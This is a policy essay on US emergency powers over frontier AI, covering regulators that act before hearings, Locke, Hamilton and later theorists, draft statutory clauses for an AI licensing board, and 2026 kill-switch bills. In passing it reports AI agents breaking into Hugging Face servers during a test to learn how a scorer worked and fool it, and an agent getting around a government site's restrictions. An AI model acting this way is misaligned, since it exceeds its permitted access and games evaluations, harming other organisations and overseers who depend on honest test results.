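### Regulators that act first and hold hearings later

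The second premise treats slowness as part of being a regulator. Several American regulators can act immediately and hear objections afterwards.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an order effective at once if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if it believes that a violation was wilful. The licence holder must obey before it can contest the order, but it can then demand a hearing or ask for quick relief by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". On 31 March 1987 the commission used this power to shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for more than two years.

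Since 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has exercised the commission's powers alone during an emergency at a licensed plant, so several members don't have to agree in a hurry. The chairman must report to the other members when the emergency ends.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department, can issue emergency safety orders without notice. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type, then let them fly again after inspections later that month. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets a single federal inspector immediately halt a dangerous surface mine, partly because the operator gets a prompt hearing afterwards.

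The model board's power to order a pause is one such power. Federal law normally requires a multi-member board to announce its meetings a week ahead, but a majority of its members can shorten the notice when the board's business requires it.

The board has at most 30 days to review a licence application. If the president needs a system tonight and the review is on day ten, the board can approve the application tonight. If it refuses, the board and the president disagree about whether the system is safe enough, and the argument from speed no longer applies. The argument also fails in the earlier scenario, where the board had already turned the developer down.

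A good objection to all this is that a regulator with the power to act at once may not use it. On 10 March 2019 a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft within two days. The FAA waited until 13 March, saying it lacked the data to act sooner, and President Trump announced the grounding himself. Presidential pressure may well have helped, but Trump didn't need to bypass the FAA, which issued the order under its own legal authority.

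A president can also cause the delay by dismissing three of the board's five members, then cite the board's inability to act as the reason for bypassing it.

### What the executive knows, and for how long it acts

How much the president knows depends on the kind of crisis. Intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign state is about to steal a model's weights or attack the power grid, and the board may not be cleared to hear about it. The executive is probably better informed than anyone about that kind of threat.

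If a company loses control of its own model, the company usually finds out first, and the government depends on being told. No law compelled OpenAI to disclose the July incident, according to Booth. California and New York require large developers to report critical incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Illinois has passed a bill that requires critical safety failures to be reported within 72 hours, according to CPO Magazine. That is longer than the roughly two days the agents needed in July to get from usable credentials to administrator-level access. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site, and TechSpot reports that the authorities didn't hear about it until September.

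Early information is also unreliable. The jailbreak behind the June 2026 shutdown looked much less alarming once Anthropic had tested weaker models. In July OpenAI first said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents could already produce the answers by then and had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Someone could have stopped the attack without knowing the motive, but would have needed to know it to judge whether the same model was safe to use the next day.

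Promises that emergency action will be temporary have a mixed record. The export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, while the Energy Department has kept one Michigan coal plant open with seven consecutive short orders. A president who makes the promise sincerely may still find that ending the order looks riskier than renewing it each time it expires. Even a one-day order can have permanent effects if it makes a company publish a model's weights.

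### Locke and Hamilton on speed

John Locke gave the classic defence of emergency power in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He reasoned that legislatures don't sit all the time and are too large and slow to deal with sudden dangers. He therefore argued that the executive may act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it", a power he called prerogative. He gave the example of pulling down an innocent man's house to keep a fire from spreading.

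The best reply comes from Locke himself, who thought the people took nothing from a ruler when they defined part of the prerogative by law, because the ruler had only ever held it for their benefit. Congress would have done this by giving the board authority over dangerous AI. Locke also worried that good rulers set precedents for bad ones, and he admitted that when a ruler abused this power there could be "no judge on earth" between ruler and people.

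A president's lawyers could still argue that the board's statute has no emergency clause, and claim prerogative to act in a crisis that Congress failed to foresee. That claim would be weak for an order to stop, since Congress gave the board a pause power for such cases. It would be slightly stronger for an order to proceed, because the fastest option under the statute is an early decision by the board.

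Alexander Hamilton argued for a single president in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788) because "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" come more easily to one person than to a group. His criticism of executive councils applies quite well to a board of five, whose members can disagree, delay and blame one another.

But Hamilton was defending the design of the presidency, and he did not claim that a president could disregard statutes. In the same essay he wrote that quick decisions in a legislature are more often harmful than useful, so he did not think every institution should aim for speed. He also favoured a single executive because the public would know whom to blame. A secret order to an AI company would be fast, but the public would not know whom to hold responsible. A regulator can get most of what Hamilton wanted by letting its chair act alone for a few days, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission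 does.

### Three modern theories

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges and legislators should largely defer to the executive in an emergency. They accept that governments make mistakes under pressure, but doubt that judges, who know less and move more slowly, would catch enough of them to justify interfering.

This argument is about which institution is better placed to decide, and a specialist board compares much better with the White House than a court does. The board would have read the developer's application and could have inspected the developer's premises. Posner and Vermeule could answer that the board sees only the AI risk, whereas the president also has to consider rival states and the armed forces. That is true, but it is a reason for the president to tell the board about these concerns, unless secrecy really prevents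 it.

Stephen Holmes raised a broader objection in *In Case of Emergency* (2009). He argued that hospital emergency staff follow fixed protocols because people under extreme time pressure skip steps and misjudge what they see. Posner and Vermeule would say that new threats don't fit old rules, and they have a point with AI because models change quickly. But a protocol can be as simple as phoning the board before issuing the order, which is good advice whatever the model can do.

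In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman proposed letting the president act alone for a week or two, after which emergency powers would lapse unless a majority of Congress approved them. Each approval would last about two months. The first extension would need 60% of the votes, the second 70%, and every later one 80%. If the rule applied in each house, then after roughly six and a half months 21 of the 100 senators could end an emergency by refusing to extend it, whereas today 34 senators can keep one going by upholding the president's veto of a resolution to end it.

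Ackerman wrote about terrorism and mass detention, but his first deadline, a vote at the end of the first week, also suits a training run well. A run at the 2023 reporting threshold takes about 29 days, so it would be about a quarter complete at the time of the vote. Like other forms of automatic expiry, the scheme works less well for deployment, which can take a day, and it could end powers that the country still needed in a long war.

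Oren Gross argued instead in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that stretching the law to cover every emergency damages it for ordinary times. He proposed that officials who believe they must break the law should do so openly, admit it and ask the public to approve afterwards. Congress might show approval by passing a law to protect them, or a jury might do so by refusing to convict. Without approval, they would face the consequences, and that uncertainty should make them hesitate.

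Abraham Lincoln came close to this in 1861, when he expanded the army and navy after the attack on Fort Sumter while Congress was out of session. In July he told Congress that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that it would ratify them. Congress approved his military orders in August.

Gross's theory depends on a real risk of punishment, and that risk has shrunk. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts, and a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes. Presidents also have so many emergency statutes that their lawyers rarely have to admit that an action is illegal. In its opinion on the Sable pipeline, for instance, the Justice Department argued that the order was legal.

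Even if a president asked for approval, the request might come too late to leave a real choice. Congress could condemn an unlawful training run after the military had come to rely on the model, but members would then be voting on whether to take it away from the military.

### Why orders to stop and to proceed need different tests

Suppose that shutting down an AI system for three days would cost its users and developer $100 million, and would prevent $20 billion of harm if the danger is real. The shutdown is worth its cost if the probability of real danger is above:

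$100 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.5%

An 18-day shutdown at the same daily cost would cost $600 million and raise the required probability to 3%. These figures are invented, though they show why thin evidence can justify a short stop but not a long one. A president therefore has a reasonable case for ordering a stop without the board, provided that the board isn't available and somebody reviews the evidence within days.

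A wrongful shutdown still does damage, some of it irreversible. A patient may die if hospital staff lose access to a system they rely on. The June shutdown interrupted repairs to critical software, and allied governments noticed. At the G7 summit that month, foreign leaders reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee their access to advanced models, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. Harsh shutdowns could also make companies slower to report problems, which would hurt a government that relies on those reports.

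A president who orders a system to go ahead without the board's approval can't count the system's whole value as a benefit of the order. On day ten of a 30-day review, bypassing the board gains at most 20 days of use, plus the system's value in cases where the board would have wrongly refused it. The harm may be permanent, because no later ruling can recover a system that has escaped its developer's control or weights that have been stolen.

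The case for an order to proceed is strongest during an attack. If hackers were shutting down hospitals across the country and only an unlicensed model could find the flaw they were using, twenty days would be far too long to wait, and refusing to use the model could lead to deaths. If the board's members can't be reached, it is hard to argue that the president should do nothing.

But that emergency calls for a few engineers to use the model on one task, under guard, for as long as the attack lasts. It doesn't justify releasing the model to the public or training a larger one over the following month. These limits would also make the president's decision easier to reverse, although a model able to stop such an attack might also be able to escape, as OpenAI's models did in July.

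## Drafting an AGI oversight law that keeps working in an emergency

The model board's statute has no emergency clause, so a president's lawyers can argue that Congress left the president free to use other powers. Congress could amend the statute to rule out most such uses. The sample clauses here would block the main ways around the board and let it act fast enough that a president has less reason to bypass it. In these clauses, "the Board" is the model board and a "covered system" is an AI system above the board's compute threshold.

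### Making the board's procedure exclusive

> This Act provides the exclusive means by which the United States may permit, compel or halt the training or deployment of a covered system. A later law changes this rule only if it expressly does so and names this Act.

Congress has tried this kind of clause on wiretapping. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 requires the government to get an order from a special court before it taps communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. A companion clause made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance. FISA also let the president conduct this surveillance without court orders for up to 15 days after Congress declared war.

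President Bush's NSA programme of warrantless surveillance, which began after the September 11 attacks, bypassed the FISA court. FISA made surveillance a crime "except as authorized by statute". In January 2006, the Justice Department argued that Congress had passed such a statute days after the attacks, when it authorised "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. That law didn't mention surveillance, but the department had a respectable precedent. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), five justices had accepted that the same general words allowed the military to detain an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, despite an older law against detaining citizens without an act of Congress.

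The argument against the department was stronger. Congress had allowed only 15 days of surveillance without a court order in a declared war, so it is hard to believe that a vaguer law silently suspended the court's role for years. But the courts never settled the question. A federal judge in Detroit ruled against the programme in 2006, and an appeals court threw the case out a year later because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the NSA had listened to them.

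In 2008 Congress rewrote the clause so that only an "express statutory authorization" for surveillance can add to the exclusive means. That change answers the 2006 argument, and the sample clause takes the same approach. The National Emergencies Act (NEA) has a similar rule, under which a later law can supersede its declaration procedure only if it refers to the procedure specifically.

Read literally, the word "halt" would bar a judge from shutting down a system that defrauds its users. The clause therefore needs an exception for courts that enforce general laws, such as those on fraud and privacy.

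### Naming the emergency statutes

> No power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Defense Production Act, the Export Control Reform Act or any other law, with or without a declared emergency, lets an official permit or require what this Act forbids. Nor does any such power let an official take a licensed system out of use in the United States, except by the presidential pause in this Act.

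A draft AI bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 doesn't say which other government powers it would override. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill bars every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Yet *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that the bill doesn't replace the government's national security authorities or export controls. It is hard to see how both could be true of a letter like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June, so a judge would have to decide whether the bar or the existing powers applied.

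Congress should also put the same limit in each of the other statutes, because officials planning an order will read those first. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, for example, is in IEEPA itself, and it helped TikTok block a presidential order.

The clause's main drawback is that it could weaken ordinary sanctions. The government needs to be able to stop a developer from serving Iran's army or sending model weights to China, and the clause allows that as long as Americans keep their access. But the June letter formally covered only foreigners, and Americans lost access anyway. The clause therefore has to apply whenever a company can't reasonably obey an order without cutting off its American users. Officials could fairly object that a developer might avoid building nationality checks to escape sanctions. The board could deal with that by making such checks a condition of the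 licence.

If Congress won't go this far, it could at least attach conditions to every order that restricts a model. The Center for American Progress proposes a clear but temporary executive power, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would apply "regardless of the authority used". That requirement matters most, because an official could otherwise avoid the safeguards by citing a different law.

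### Removing the liability shield

> Neither section 707 of the Defense Production Act nor the immunity clause of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects anyone who trains or deploys a covered system without a licence or against an order of the Board. Refusing to do what this Act forbids is not an offence.

At present, section 707 may protect a company from the board's fines if it obeys an order to proceed, while refusing the order is a crime. The clause removes that protection and makes refusal lawful. Its second sentence is essential, because without it a company would break a federal law whether it obeyed or refused.

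The clause could be harsh on a company that obeyed in good faith during a real attack. Congress could let the board waive the penalty if the company reported the order to the board within 24 hours. That would also give companies a reason to reveal secret orders.

The threat of liability deters companies only if they believe it, and the surveillance case gives them reason to doubt it. Customers filed dozens of suits against phone companies that had helped the NSA, but the same 2008 law that tightened the exclusivity clause gave those companies retroactive immunity, and the courts dismissed the suits. A president can also pardon crimes, so the Act should rely mainly on civil fines and on court orders to stop a run or delete the weights.

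### An immediate pause by one member

> One member of the Board is on duty at all times. The duty member may order a developer to pause a covered system if the member has reasonable grounds to believe the system poses an imminent danger of serious harm. The pause takes effect at once and ends after 72 hours unless a majority of members extend it.

With this power the board could act on a Sunday night, and a president could no longer claim that five people were too slow to convene. One person could keep a pause in place alone for up to 72 hours, and the full board could extend it for as long as the danger lasts. The worst of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a shorter limit could have expired in the middle of it.

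FISA has a comparable emergency route. The attorney general may approve surveillance first and apply to the court afterwards. The deadline for applying was originally 24 hours, which Congress extended to 72 hours in December 2001 and to seven days in 2008. Bush's officials still called the route too slow, because the attorney general had to be satisfied beforehand that the application would meet all the usual requirements. The duty member's test should therefore be much easier to meet than the board's ordinary one.

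A duty member could still refuse to act, perhaps to please a president who can dismiss the whole board. Congress could let any two other members issue the same order. It should also let a majority lift a pause early, in case the duty member misuses the power.

A board that can only say no quickly leaves the president with one good argument for an order to proceed, which is the attack that only an unlicensed model can stop. A companion clause would answer it:

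> During an attack or disaster, a majority of members may permit a named team to use an unlicensed system for one stated task, under guard, for up to 14 days.

Members under pressure might grant such permits on weak evidence, as the FDA did with hydroxychloroquine. The board should therefore publish its minimum conditions for guarding a system before anyone asks for a permit, since an early commitment protected the FDA's vaccine standard.

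### A presidential power to stop that runs out

> The President may order a developer to pause a covered system for up to 14 days, after finding in writing that the system poses an imminent danger of serious harm that the Board has not dealt with. The President shall give the reasons to the developer, the Board and Congress within 24 hours. The order ends after 14 days unless the Board adopts it or Congress approves it by law. The President may not repeat the order on substantially the same facts.

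A president who had no lawful way to stop a dangerous system would probably stretch another statute, as the Commerce Department did in June. The clause therefore allows a two-week stop, although some supporters of the board would prefer to give the president no emergency power. It does not let the president order a system to proceed, because a mistaken order to proceed does much more lasting damage than a mistaken two-week stop.

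Automatic expiry avoids the veto problem that *Chadha* created, because Congress must pass a new law only to continue the order, and the president will gladly sign that law. It also means that delay in Congress would end the president's order, whereas in 2025 the House protected him by not counting days toward the deadline for a vote on ending the tariff emergencies.

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 uses a version of legislative confirmation. The cabinet can declare an emergency at once but must, within seven sitting days, ask both houses of Parliament to confirm it, and a vote against it in either house ends it. A "public order emergency" lasts at most 30 days unless the government renews it. An inquiry must follow any emergency declared under the Act. The Act is a last resort, covering only emergencies that Canada can't deal with effectively under any other law.

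Justin Trudeau's government invoked Canada's Emergencies Act for the first time on 14 February 2022, against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings over COVID-19 rules. Police gained extra powers, and banks froze protesters' accounts without court orders. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration 185 to 151 on 21 February. The government ended the emergency two days later, before the Senate had voted.

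Canada's reviewers then disagreed about whether the government had met the legal test. The inquiry, led by Justice Paul Rouleau, concluded with some reluctance in February 2023 that it had. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court found that it hadn't, because police had been handling most of the blockades under ordinary law and economic disruption wasn't the threat of serious violence that the Act required. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his ruling in January 2026.

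The emergency lasted nine days, and the coming Senate vote may have helped keep it short, although police had already cleared Ottawa. The Act's definitions also gave judges a standard to enforce, which the NEA mostly doesn't. But the Commons voted largely on party lines to confirm a declaration that the courts later found unlawful, and the first ruling took nearly two years. Congress should therefore specify that its approval of a pause doesn't settle whether the pause was legal, and it should give the developer a faster way to get a court ruling.

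### Clearances and classified systems

> The executive branch shall decide a nominee's clearance before the Senate votes on the nomination, and a staff member's clearance within 30 days. The Board may not license a system for an agency that withholds information about that system. No agency may spend money on training a covered system until it has told the duty member, whatever the classification.

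A law that ordered the president to give a named person a security clearance would be open to challenge under the broad reading of *Egan*. These sentences instead rely on powers Congress clearly has. The Senate can refuse to vote on a nominee without a clearance, and Congress decides what agencies may spend.

The second sentence applies only to the agency's own systems. If withheld information blocked any licence, an agency could hold up a commercial developer it disliked by refusing to hand over a report.

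The president could still revoke a member's clearance later. Congress could require a written reason specific to that member within seven days, with a copy to the intelligence committees, much as it does when the CIA director blocks an inspector general. That wouldn't restore the member's access, but it would keep a president from removing it quietly. No deadline can guarantee that officials running a secret programme will obey the rule on spending, and the board would probably need an informant to learn that they hadn't.

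### A right to sue and a fast court

> The Board may sue any person or official to enforce this Act, through its own lawyers, whatever position the Attorney General takes. A developer, state or other party injured by a breach may also sue. A three-judge court in Washington shall rule on temporary relief within 72 hours. Any appeal goes directly to the Supreme Court.

The clause gives the board the right to sue, which the official in *Newport News* lacked, and lets it go to court without the Justice Department's approval. The direct appeal removes one of the stages that added months to the tariff and pipeline disputes.

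The board's power to sue is vulnerable under *Slaughter*, because a president who can dismiss the members can dismiss them for suing him. A court might also regard such a suit as a dispute within the executive branch that the president is entitled to settle. The board's suits against companies are safer than its suits against officials, but dismissing the members would end both.

Private plaintiffs are the backup, but Congress can't excuse them from showing a concrete injury. The False Claims Act offers an established way around that. It lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the government and keep part of the money, and the Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that such plaintiffs have standing because they are pursuing the government's own claim. Congress could let people sue unlicensed developers on the same terms. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that the Act's arrangement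 is unconstitutional because it gives executive power to people nobody appointed, so this method might not survive either. It would still be worth including, because an insider at the developer is the person most likely to know about an unlicensed run.

### Quorum and funding

> Three members form a quorum for licensing decisions, and one member may order a pause. If no member remains, the Board's senior career safety official may order pauses for up to 180 days. Existing licences continue, and no application is approved by default. The Board receives its licence fees automatically.

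A board can lack a quorum for years. The Merit Systems Protection Board, the personnel board in *Egan*, had none from January 2017 to March 2022. The National Labor Relations Board decided nearly 600 cases with only two of its five members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court held that it had lacked the power to do so. A clause that states what one or two members may do would prevent such a ruling. Giving a career official the pause power is legally less secure, because officers with that much authority normally need Senate confirmation, though a strict time limit helps.

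The rule against licences by default is the hardest choice here. Without it, a president could dismiss the board's members and wait for every application to succeed on day 31. But the rule means that those dismissals would freeze the whole industry, and developers would press Congress to repeal the Act. The freeze is still the better risk, because Congress can end it in a week by confirming new members but can't undo a training run that the board never reviewed.

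Automatic fees matter because an agency's own head can decline to request its standing funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, its acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

### The bills before Congress

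None of the main proposals would create an independent board. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a developer to restrict or shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, it had gained sponsors from both parties by October but had not received a recorded vote.

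Lieu's bill covers systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. The order must be proportionate, and the company must preserve the model's weights and records. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

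The Secretary can act only after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. Examples are an unintended action that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and a system that pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the two crises of that summer, and complains that in June Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". But it doesn't clearly cover either of them:

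- In June, officials feared what somebody might do with the Fable 5 jailbreak, but no incident on the list had happened.
- In July, OpenAI's models broke out during a test, and the definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could answer that an attack on another company's servers is no longer a test. That is probably right, but a drafter could remove the doubt in one sentence.

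The fine for disobeying an order would be up to $20 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times its daily AI revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could pay the fine while it argued in court.

The larger problem for the model board is that Lieu's bill sets no expiry date for orders and places no limit on any other power. If Congress passed it as written alongside the board's statute, the president would gain another power to order a stop and keep all those he already had.

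A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), gives the power to the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two sponsors, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. Covering development and internal use is an advantage because a model can escape before anyone sells it. Final orders last up to 90 days but can be renewed, according to PolicyRisk. Renewals can continue for a long time, as the Energy Department's series of 90-day orders for one coal plant has shown.

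Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to suspend an AI model to a court rather than the executive. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text with no sponsor, an empty findings section, and penalties still in brackets.

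| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause |
| Duration | No limit | About 45 days if provisional, then up to 90, renewable | 45 days at first |
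| Maximum civil fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day | Left open |

The draft would protect a developer well against a repeat of June. Officials would have had to prove their case to a judge, and they would have lost if Anthropic's later tests were right. The same features would make a real danger harder to stop. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce and would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model running (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

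Mowshowitz argues that a dangerous model should be taken offline before the decision is debated. He is right about short pauses, because a mistaken pause loses days and a late one may be useless. It is better for a judge to review a pause soon after it starts, with authority to weigh the harm of pausing against the harm of not pausing. Cimino has said that the power must not be so hard to use that nobody uses it, so Anthropic may move toward this approach.

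### Limits that no drafting can remove

A later Congress can repeal any of these clauses, and could suspend the whole Act with one sentence in an urgent spending bill. It can probably do so without following the rule about naming the Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that Congress may change an earlier law "expressly or by implication". The naming rule is still strong evidence of what Congress meant, and judges will usually respect it.

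A president may also claim that Congress has no constitutional power over the matter. The Justice Department did so in 2006, when it argued that if FISA forbade the NSA's programme, FISA was unconstitutional to that extent. A similar claim would be fairly strong for a model that the armed forces were using in battle, but weak for a commercial developer's training run, which is much more like the steel mills Truman seized.

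Courts may also defer to the executive branch. No clause can make a judge confident enough to reject a general's sworn statement that a system is needed immediately. But Congress can tell courts to decide the legal questions for themselves, and it can limit the factual questions to a few that are easy to check. For example, a judge can check in a minute, without secret evidence, whether the board granted a licence.

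### The two scenarios under the amended law

Suppose again that the board refuses a licence and the president orders the training run under the Defense Production Act. The amended statute expressly forbids that order, so the president is now plainly in Justice Jackson's third category, and his lawyers have to rely on the Constitution alone.

The developer may still want to train. But it has lost its protection from fines, it can refuse without committing a crime, and it can hope for leniency only if it tells the board about the order within a day. Most companies' lawyers would advise waiting for a court ruling. If the developer starts training anyway, the board sues, and the judges rule on temporary relief within 72 hours, when a 29-day run would be about a tenth complete.

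The president's best response is to dismiss all five board members on the first night. Even then, no licence is granted by default, the career official can still order a pause, and an employee or a rival can still sue, though the pause and the lawsuits each raise constitutional doubts. The president could also move the training run into a secret military programme and ignore the rule on spending, in which case enforcement would depend on somebody telling the board or Congress. If he believes that the country needs the system, his lawful course is to ask Congress for an act that names the oversight statute.

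In the other scenario, the president wants a licensed system offline by midnight because foreign intelligence officers are using it. Officials call the duty member, who already has clearance to read the evidence. The duty member might pause the whole system for 72 hours, or order the developer to cut off the suspicious accounts while engineers look for others.

If the duty member refuses, the president can order a pause himself and give his reasons within a day. The developer can challenge those reasons in the same fast court. The order ends on day 14 unless the board or Congress adopts it. The June controls lasted 18 days. The president can also still use IEEPA to sanction the foreign officers, as long as American users keep their access.

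The amended law offers less protection against informal pressure. An official could phone the developer, mention the 14-day power and ask it to withdraw the system voluntarily. If the developer agreed, there would be no order for the board to review or for a court to suspend.
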